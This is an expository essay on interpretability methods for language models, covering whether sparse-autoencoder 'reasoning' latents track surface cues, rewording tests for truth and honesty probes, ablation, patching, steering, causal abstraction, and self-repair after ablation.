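A latent qualified as a reasoning feature only if it fired reliably on reasoning, did not fire on phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and kept firing when the wording changed. None of the 248 latents qualified, nor did any of 126 more from the other configurations. One latent fired on "First, I need to remove the core of the apple". Another fired on a first-person solution to a subtraction problem about stickers, but not on an impersonal version with the same arithmetic.

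Gemini usually found the three counterexamples quickly. For 75% of the 153 latents in Ma and colleagues' statistics, it needed at most two rounds, so at least three of ten attempts of each kind succeeded. Three counterexamples may seem a low bar, since a good detector of reasoning could still make occasional mistakes, but these latents failed more often than that, at least when Gemini was deliberately looking for failures.

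A more serious problem is that Gemini put some of the texts in the wrong cell. One text that supposedly contains no reasoning describes someone working out which car tyre looks low, which is simple practical reasoning. One reworded text replaces a plan for analysing the ethics of AI with a single statement about where the risks are greatest, so there is little reasoning left for a latent to detect. Gemini also made the final classification. The apple and sticker examples are much better, but the experiment would be stronger if people checked that every text has the intended property.

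### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues' simplified model of sparsity gives a reason to expect such latents. In symbols, the activation on a reasoning text is a fixed cue plus a varying pattern:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $g$ is the varying pattern, which they treat as random. The pattern is spread evenly over $m$ other directions and has an expected squared length of 1.

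The sparsity penalty takes $\lambda/2$ off the amount along each direction and removes anything smaller. A typical amount along one of the $m$ directions is $b/\sqrt m$, so the ratio of the cutoff to this amount is

$$u = \frac{\lambda/2}{b/\sqrt m} = \frac{\lambda\sqrt m}{2b}$$

Spreading the same pattern over more directions raises $u$, because each amount gets smaller while the cutoff stays the same. Averaging over the random pattern gives the share of its squared length, or energy, that survives:

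$$\frac{\mathbb E\lVert z_{\text{pattern}}\rVert^2}{b^2} = 2\big[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\phi(u)\big] \;\le\; \frac{2\phi(u)}{u}$$

The function $\phi$ is the bell curve and $1-\Phi(u)$ is the area under it beyond $u$. The simpler bound on the right follows because that area is never larger than $\phi(u)/u$. For a penalty ratio $\lambda/b$ of 0.5, $u$ is $\sqrt m/4$:

| Directions $m$ | $u$ | Bound on surviving energy | Exact value |
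|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.24% |

A cue with the same total energy ($a=b$) keeps $(1-0.25)^2$, or 56%, of its energy however many directions the pattern occupies. Some SAEs instead keep only the $K$ largest amounts, and Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share is then at most $K(2\ln(2m)+2)/m$. This bound falls much more slowly. With $K=5$, it is 63% for 100 directions and 9% for 1,000.

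The calculation assumes that the random pattern averages to zero, so the cue is the only thing that all reasoning texts share. If reasoning also added a fixed amount along a direction of its own, the SAE would keep that component just as easily as the cue. The theorem explains why an SAE would miss reasoning that has no shared direction, but it isn't evidence that reasoning lacks one.

Ma and colleagues stress that their results concern single latents. Reasoning could be spread over many latents or represented nonlinearly, and some latents could respond to both a cue and reasoning. The theorem counts against reasoning being spread thinly over many latents, because the penalty would remove most of such a pattern from the latents as a whole. The network's own activations could still contain the pattern.

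A latent computed from one token's activation may also be too small a unit. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), latents from a token-level SAE predicted most properties of a reasoning step about as poorly as simple statistical baselines did, even after another network combined them across the whole step. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains SAEs on longer chunks of text instead. It counts a latent as semantic only if no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, is enough to explain its typical examples. This is a stricter way to read examples, but it doesn't replace changing the text.

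### Does better performance rescue the label?

Some evidence points the other way. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, increased the activation of "reasoning" latents and found that performance on reasoning benchmarks rose by 2.2% and the written reasoning became 20.5% longer. They also found these latents only in models with reasoning abilities. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that steering models toward better strategies raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

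Latents that respond to cues could also produce these downstream effects. Both methods use cue words to find their latents. Galichin and colleagues look for latents that fire on reasoning vocabulary, and the other method first selects latents that make strategy keywords more likely. A latent for "wait" could improve a model's answers by making it write "wait" and then check its work. The latent might also appear only in reasoning models because those models use the word in a special way.

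Ma and colleagues ran a small steering check of their own, in which they took the top three latents in one configuration and added each one's direction at twice its highest observed activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On a mathematics competition, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two latents and stayed the same for the third. The abstract calls the changes "minimal", which doesn't fit the largest drops. The drops don't support the "reasoning" label either, since steering this strong could simply disrupt the model's writing.

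Suppressing latents raises a similar problem. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing three prominent "reasoning" latents also severely disrupted the model's mathematical notation and its boxing of final answers. The paper concludes that the model doesn't process reasoning and formatting in independent modules. Another possibility is that the latents mainly track formatting, which nearly always accompanies mathematical reasoning.

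### Rewording tests of truth and honesty

Rewording causes problems for honesty labels as well as reasoning labels. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studies a direction for honesty in models fine-tuned to give wrong answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the direction scored at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions in all five models. Replacing individual words lowered the score about as much as translating the questions into another language and back.

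A failure like this counts against the direction, but the network might represent honesty in some other way. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) addressed the same difficulty for truth in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered text. The new probes also separated true from false less well as the statements became less like ordinary text, measured by the probability the model assigned to them.

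They conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar wording. But the models' own true-or-false judgements also got worse. If a model no longer classifies a garbled statement as true, a feature that tracks its judgement should weaken too. Rewording is a fair test of a feature only if the network can still detect the concept in the new text, so researchers should check the model's answers alongside the feature.

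*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the opposite result for a signal of whether an answer is correct. The researchers took correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions and made five versions of each. Within the directions they studied, activations varied 17 times as much between correct and incorrect answers as between versions of the same answer. However, the versions only added phrases such as "Simply put" before an unchanged answer, so the test rules out dependence on the opening phrase but not on cues within the answer.

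A truth probe may also rely on the answer that the model is about to give. When a model answers honestly, it outputs "true" exactly when the statement is true, so a probe trained on honest answers could detect either the statement's truth or the upcoming answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends including deceptive answers in the training set where labelled examples exist, and varying the output symbol independently of the answer's meaning.

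Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) made the most systematic check of whether latents fire when they should, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fired and asked it for ten similar ones. Of 1,347 latents that had scored well on interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts do not seem to explain these failures. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

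Most of these latents did well, about 6% did badly, and average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more latents. But the test doesn't distinguish latents that track a concept from latents that track a cue, because a text written to resemble the examples will often contain the same cue. The filtering may also have favoured simpler latents, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge.

A latent may also miss a text for reasons unrelated to cues. Sometimes a more specific latent fires in its place, an effect called feature absorption. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input could alter an SAE's readings without notably affecting the model's own activations. When a rewording stops a latent from firing, the cause may therefore be the SAE rather than how the network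 represents the concept. Ma and colleagues' ordinary texts are useful here because absorption can explain why a latent misses some reasoning, but not why it fires on a text about an apple.

### What Fodor's theory implies about the latents

Ma and colleagues don't discuss Fodor, so applying asymmetric dependence to their results is an interpretation. Suppose that a latent fires on "wait" without reasoning and doesn't fire on reasoning without "wait". Reasoning then triggers it only through the word:

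$$\text{reasoning} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{“wait”} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{latent}$$

If an experimenter edits the SAE's encoder so that the latent ignores "wait", reasoning stops triggering the latent too. If writers instead stop using "wait" when they reason, reasoning no longer triggers the latent but the word still does. Because the law linking reasoning to the latent depends on the law linking the word to it, and not the reverse, the latent means "wait" according to the theory.

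Fodor's theory is easier to defend here than in the case of dogs and foxes. Greenberg objected that one law depends on another only if its mechanism contains the whole of the other's and something more. This case meets that condition, because the path from reasoning to the latent includes the path from the word to the latent. Cummins objected that Fodor has to break the two laws at different kinds of link. Here the law connecting the word to the latent has only one link, so there is no choice about where to break it.

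For most of the actual latents, though, the insertion test shows that cues trigger them without reasoning, but we don't know whether reasoning triggers them without cues. If a latent responded to each independently, neither law would depend on the other, and the latent would at best mean "reasoning or 'wait'", not either one alone.

The 248 latents in the second test have both halves if Gemini's texts are sound, but it is uncertain which cue each one represents. Gemini gave several latents in the same model nearly the same description, something like "First, I need to", and its counterexamples often contain several such phrases at once. To find out, a researcher would have to vary those phrases one at a time.

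### Can a latent in a text model mean anything but text?

The argument that the latent means "wait" would also imply that a "dog" latent means certain sequences of tokens rather than dogs. A text model receives only tokens, so dogs, lies and evaluations can affect its latents only through them. If people wrote about dogs in completely different words, dogs would no longer trigger the "dog" latent, but the old sequences still would. This is the objection about retinal patterns, with tokens in place of light. By the same reasoning, the latent would mean the activation that the network computes from the tokens, because that activation is what the SAE reads.

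A latent that fired on reasoning in any wording would at least not depend on any single sequence. But a model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many sequences, and its response to each is fixed once training ends. In principle, one could list every sequence that triggers the latent. Under the theory, the latent's meaning would then seem to be this enormous list rather than reasoning.

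Reasoning presents the same problem as dogs, even though a written argument consists of words, because whether a sequence of words is an argument depends on what the words mean. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "therefore" and "although" tomorrow, many sequences that had expressed good arguments would no longer do so, yet an unchanged model would respond to them exactly as before. The law about reasoning would then fail even though the law about the sequences still held. Only properties of the tokens themselves, such as containing the word "wait", avoid this problem.

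Goldstein and Levinstein reject the broader worry that a system whose only inputs are strings of text can't represent the world. They argue that if representation means carrying information, language models face no special barrier. They also apply another of Fodor's conditions to language models, that representations must have causal powers. Neither point removes the difficulty for asymmetric dependence, which concerns how the causes of a state are related.

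A better reply is that people are in the same position. Everything a person sees arrives as a pattern of light on the retina, so if the objection shows that a model's latents mean only token sequences, it also shows that a person's thoughts of dogs are about light. Touching a dog or walking around it only adds more patterns to the list. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt Fodor's theory or add to it, not to think that language models are worse off than people. Changing the words and the reasoning separately can help us choose between the labels "reasoning" and "wait", but the objection can't, because it applies equally to every latent.

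## Experiments that change the activation

Changing the input can show what makes a latent fire, but not how the latent affects the model's output. To test that effect, a researcher keeps the text fixed, changes the activation, and runs the remaining layers. Let $h$ be the activation on a text $x$, and let $F_x(h)$ be the output that the remaining layers compute from it. The subscript is needed because the output also depends on activations at other positions, which still come from $x$.

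### Ablation, activation patching and steering

Ablation removes a latent's contribution. If the latent has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the researcher compares

$$F_x(h) \quad \text{with} \quad F_x(h - z_i d_i)$$

Ablating a latent shows how the output on a given text would have changed if the latent had not fired. Ablating a "reasoning" latent may have no effect on a recipe, where the latent is already off, even if it has a large effect on algebra.

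Setting a latent to zero only makes sense if zero means that the concept is absent. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses erasure only for medical symptoms, which a patient can lack. It doesn't use erasure for gender or occupation, because the alternative to one value of these concepts is another value.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, explain it in three steps. The researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which the model completes with "Berlin". Finally, the researcher repeats the Germany run but overwrites one component's activation with the one stored from the France run. If the answer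 changes to "Paris", that component carries some difference between the two prompts, and the later layers use it. The patch doesn't reveal which difference, since France and Germany also differ in language, location and spelling.

Pasting the France value into the Germany run tests whether the component is enough to produce "Paris", while pasting the Germany value into the France run tests whether "Paris" depends on that component.

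Steering adds $\alpha d_i$ to the activation to test what the model would write if the direction were more strongly present than it is on the original text. The researcher chooses $\alpha$, which may exceed any value that occurs naturally. Unlike ablation, steering also works where the latent is off, so it can show that a direction is able to influence the output even on text where the model doesn't normally use it.

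### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An experiment is more informative if the hypothesis predicts how the output will change, and not just that it will. Suppose a network adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher thinks that it follows this algorithm:

$$S = a + b, \qquad y = S + c$$

The researcher also thinks that a particular group of activations, $Z$, holds the value of $S$. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. On the input (4, 5, 6) it outputs 15, and $S$ should be 9. An interchange intervention copies $Z$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). The possible results correspond to different hypotheses about $Z$:

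| What $Z$ holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the later layers use | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| $a$ alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $a + b$ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The final answer | 15 |

An output of 12 supports the researcher's hypothesis and counts against the other three. But if the researcher had copied $Z$ from a run on (4, 5, 3), that run's final answer would also have been 12, so the swap couldn't have separated the third hypothesis from the fourth.

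No swap of this kind can rule out the possibility that $Z$ holds $a$ and $b$ separately, because copying $Z$ would then carry over both numbers and the output would again be 12. To rule this out, the researcher has to check whether $Z$ changes when the input changes from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 1, 3).

Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, generalises this test. The hypothesis is a small causal model, and the researcher matches each of its variables to a group of activations. If swaps in the network always have the same result as the matching swaps in the small model, the small model is an exact abstraction of the network. Usually the match is imperfect, and researchers report how often it holds. Write $N$ for the network, $A$ for the algorithm, $x$ for the input being run and $x'$ for the input that supplies the new value:

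$$\text{accuracy} = P\big[\,N(x;\ Z \leftarrow Z(x')) = A(x;\ S \leftarrow S(x'))\,\big]$$

The score depends on the choice of inputs. If 60 of 100 pairs have the same $c$, a network in which $Z$ holds the final answer will still score at least 60%.

Millière and Buckner see causal abstraction as a way to unify the various interventions. Under this framework, a label like "reasoning" can't be tested with an interchange intervention until someone writes down an algorithm with a variable for reasoning and works out which output should follow when that variable changes.

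### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model relies on the properties that are easy to decode from it. They removed one grammatical property at a time from the activations that BERT feeds to its word-prediction layer, using Iterative Null Space Projection, the repeated probing and deleting described earlier. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it did about 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

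| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

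Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. But a correlation across only six properties is weak evidence, and the accuracies aren't really comparable, since always guessing the most common label scores 86% for named entities but only 59% for phrase boundaries. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a probe could find them easily, yet removing them did no harm.

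Even that result comes from an easy version of the task, in which the input included the word BERT had to predict. Elazar and colleagues also hid the word, as in BERT's training, which lowered its normal accuracy to 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when the word is hidden.

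The largest drops in the table came mostly from deleting information unrelated to the property being tested. Removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on three of the properties and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them.

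They then tried two gentler methods. Mean Projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average activation for all other labels to the average for that label. LEACE removes all linearly decodable information about a property while distorting the activation as little as possible. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points with Mean Projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 87 in the original study. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point. The main conclusion still held, at least for these three properties. Broad part of speech was the easiest to decode, and removing it lowered accuracy the least with either method.

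Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, as the original study had done. Accuracy recovered to about 97%, which suggests that the missing labels explain the damage. But accuracy was 94% before any removal, so the retraining and the supplied labels must have helped in other ways too. The check can't separate a concept from a perfectly correlated cue, and neither can Harding's control condition.

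The layer where a concept is easiest to decode can also differ from the layer where the model uses it most. *LEACE* (2023) removed part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. The damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, whereas linear probes for part of speech do best at earlier layers.

### Editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version did nearly as well (0.02%) when all games starting with one of the four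 possible opening moves were left out of its training data.

Probes could recover the board from the activations, but the probe may have computed the board itself. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers partly reversed it. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both wrong and missing moves as errors. Predictions made after the edit averaged 0.12 errors per board, while those made before it, scored against the same legal moves, averaged 2.68.

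The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors against a baseline of 2.59. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still mentions the worry that the probe computed the board. The results on impossible boards are strong evidence against this, because if the activations held only the list of moves, no change to that list could have produced those boards.

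But Li and colleagues' labels for each square (black, white or empty) were slightly wrong, and linear probes for them were right only about 75% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes were then up to 99.6% accurate, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors on average.

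The original edits worked despite the wrong label. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, so the same moves become legal under both descriptions. Distinguishing the two descriptions requires comparing turns when black is about to move with turns when white is.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the network normally gets its moves from the part that was edited. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, so the network may have a shortcut for nearly full boards. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game changed the moves as predicted, with an average of 0.112 errors.

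A successful intervention also doesn't show that only one direction works. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on mixtures of games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in another game nearly as well as that game's own probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. Partial overlap between directions can make this possible. If two directions of the same length have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding twice as much of the first moves the activation as far along the second as adding the second itself would, although it also moves the activation in a direction perpendicular to the second.

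Probes can also decode information that small networks do not use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could recover the board even from a one-layer network. According to Millière and Buckner, the follow-up interventions showed that shallow networks do not use this information to choose moves.

The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied models trained on instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. They combined activations from two texts, each describing a different beaker being emptied. The models then generated instructions consistent with both beakers being empty more often than they did after either text alone, but not always.

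### Latents that detect and latents that promote

Researchers now run similar experiments on SAE latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by Dana Arad and colleagues, gives each latent an input score for how well it detects certain words and an output score for how well it promotes them. To compute the output score, the researchers take the 20 tokens that the latent's direction most directly favours. They then turn the latent up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes.

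One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Turning it up far enough made the model repeat the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent affects the output by changing what the later layers treat as the input. Another latent, in layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Steering with it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

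This pattern follows the order of computation. Latents in the first half of the model mostly have high input scores, and latents in the last third mostly have high output scores. Few score high on both. But an input score of zero doesn't show that a latent is unrelated to the concept. A latent could fire on words that usually come just before "hair", and "hair is coming next" would be a reasonable label for both its inputs and its effect on the output.

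Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective, but this compares their result with another group's earlier figures. In their own runs, the steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (1.2 times). The filter also drops every concept whose latent fails it, so the averages before and after filtering cover different concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

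The practical lesson still seems sound. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for producing it, for several tasks and steering methods.

### One latent, different effects

Even a latent that reliably affects the output may not push it in a consistent direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent on many prompts and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed. They measured each change relative to the SAE's full reconstruction, so that reconstruction errors wouldn't count as effects of the latent.

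Removing a latent always shifts the activation along the same line, $-z_i d_i$. The later layers can still turn this shift into a different output change on each prompt. To measure the agreement, Hoang and colleagues scale each output change to length 1, giving vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and average the similarity over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} v_j \cdot v_k$$

If the latent always pushes the output the same way, $C$ is 1. If its effects are unrelated, $C$ is close to 0.

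The experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE. Some latents came from a task about which country a city is in. Others came from tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as finding where a sequence of words appeared earlier and copying the word that followed it. These latents had to fire on at least 90% of a task's prompts.

The latents from the prompt-dependent tasks clearly mattered as a group. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Removing nine latents lowered its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. But of the 239 latents selected across these tasks and SAEs, only three had effects that pointed in one direction. Among the city latents with enough data, the same was true of only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in the three SAEs.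 The city latents more often had effects confined to a few directions.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer with a fixed vector, but it doesn't refute a label like "copying". Copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising the scores of different tokens, so a perfect copying latent should have different effects on different prompts. An interchange intervention would be a fairer test, because the predicted output can change with the prompt. The selection method also doesn't rule out a label based on the prompts' format. A latent that fires at the end of nearly every prompt in a task might respond to that format, and the model could still need it to give the answer.

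### What a successful edit proves

Claims about features often go further than the experiments behind them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should match their claims to Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, which concern association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Experiment | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
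|---|---|---|
| Predict refusal from an activation | Refusal is decodable at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Change the activation and measure how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new attacks |
| Take one prompt on which the model complied, and find a change that would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

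A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The estimate depends on how one reads the verbs. For example, the study counts "encodes" as potentially a counterfactual claim, but some researchers may mean only that a probe can decode the concept.

Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without further supervision. That seems too pessimistic about activations, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with only one activation changed and observe the counterfactual output. It remains uncertain whether the changed activation represents refusal. As they note in discussing steering, a vector that reliably makes a model more honest can be used to control its behaviour, but it may combine several concepts or bypass the model's usual computation.

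Steering can't show what normally activates a feature, however well it works, because an intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. If two latents have the same direction, but one fires on reasoning and the other on "wait", steering with either gives exactly the same text. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a microelectrode in the brain triggers someone's "dog" state. This may make the person talk about dogs, but it doesn't show that dogs normally trigger that state.

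Millière and Buckner defend interventions mainly by comparing them with probing alone, which is a weaker method. They liken a probe to a device that reads the ripples on a pond after someone has thrown in block letters. The device might recover the word, but the pond doesn't represent it. Harding's criteria for representation require the system to use the information, and only an intervention can test that. Millière and Buckner add that neuroscientists can't currently control a brain as precisely as researchers can control a model.

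Their best argument is based on edits derived from a hypothesis. Nobody trained Othello-GPT to respond to edited activations, or the beaker models to continue from a combination of two texts, so if the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, memorised examples can't easily explain it. The edit itself could in principle supply the answer, but the beaker experiment failed on a similar network with random weights, which suggests that it didn't.

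This is a good defence of the claim that networks use some of the information that probes find. It gives less support to particular labels, as the confusion between "black" and "mine" shows. Millière and Buckner themselves warn that automatic labels for SAE latents may reflect spurious correlations, and that interventions can also produce illusions.

Patching can test a label better than steering can, because the value it inserts comes from a real text. Suppose a researcher records a "reasoning" latent's activation on a worked solution with every "wait" removed, then sets the latent to that value while the model answers a similar problem directly. If the latent tracks reasoning and the model uses it to reason, the answers should improve. If the latent tracks "wait", the inserted value will be close to zero and little should change. A value from a recipe with "wait" added should produce the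 opposite pattern. The researcher would have to score whether the answers are correct rather than how they are worded, since a latent that merely promotes "wait" would also change the wording.

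## How backup mechanisms and unnatural states mislead interventions

If a researcher ablates a "reasoning" latent and the model's answers stay as good as before, the model may ordinarily use that latent to reason, because another part of the model may have done the same job in its place. An edit that does change the answers can also mislead, because it may work by putting the model in a state that no text would produce. Both problems would arise even if every feature had its own direction at right angles to all the others.

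### When "without C, no E" fails

In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C when E would occur if C did, and would not occur if C did not. An ablation tests the second counterfactual. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this analysis without paying enough attention to its known problems.

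In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would break it, so the breaking doesn't depend on either throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle while Billy's does nothing, but the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw. David Lewis accepted that causation doesn't require dependence, and counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences connects them. That doesn't help with the simultaneous throws, since the breaking doesn't depend on any stage of either rock's flight.

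The same thing can happen in a network. Let the output be the larger of two signals, $y = \max(s_1, s_2)$, and suppose both signals are 5 on some input:

| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Set $s_1$ to 0 | 5 |
| Set $s_2$ to 0 | 5 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 |
| Set both to 0, then raise $s_1$ to 5 | 5 |

A researcher who removed one signal at a time would conclude that neither matters. Mueller recommends also injecting a high activation where a component is normally inactive, as in the table's last row. This would reveal each signal's effect, but as with steering, the model may never use the signal that way on ordinary text.

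It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Mueller concedes that nobody has yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components favour the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. There is more evidence for preemption, since researchers have found backup components in several models.

### What happens after an ablation

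The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that move information between tokens, help produce the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John". Removing the three heads lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

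*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers that rely on it. At the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

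Some of this repair came from later attention layers that contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from layers that normally lower the score of the top answer and now lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caused this kind of repair, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

Factual prompts are a narrow test, and removing a whole layer is a large change. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families while the models read ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. They found this repair for many heads, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the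 repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

### Repair without a backup

Repair can happen without a second component taking over. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behaved like this, though the neurons differed between prompts.

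Another cause is the rescaling step that language models apply before they compute their scores. Roughly, this step divides the final activation by its length. Suppose two heads each add 3 along the direction of the right answer, and everything else adds 4 at right angles to it. The activation is $(6, 4)$, with length 7.2, so the rescaled answer is $6/7.2 = 0.83$. Removing one head leaves $(3, 4)$, with length 5, and an answer of $3/5 = 0.6$. Dividing by 7.2 again would have given 0.42, so dividing by the smaller length recovers nearly half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat this figure as a rough indication.

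Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was there all along. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this main signal, the researchers turned it down by degrees and then reversed it, and measured how the contributions of other components changed. If a backup switched on only once the signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. They found something closer to a straight line:

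$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is component $r$'s contribution to the right verdict, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the main signal, where 1 is normal, 0 favours neither verdict, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. Of the 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning that they contribute more to the right verdict as the main signal weakens. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two intermediate strengths fairly well.

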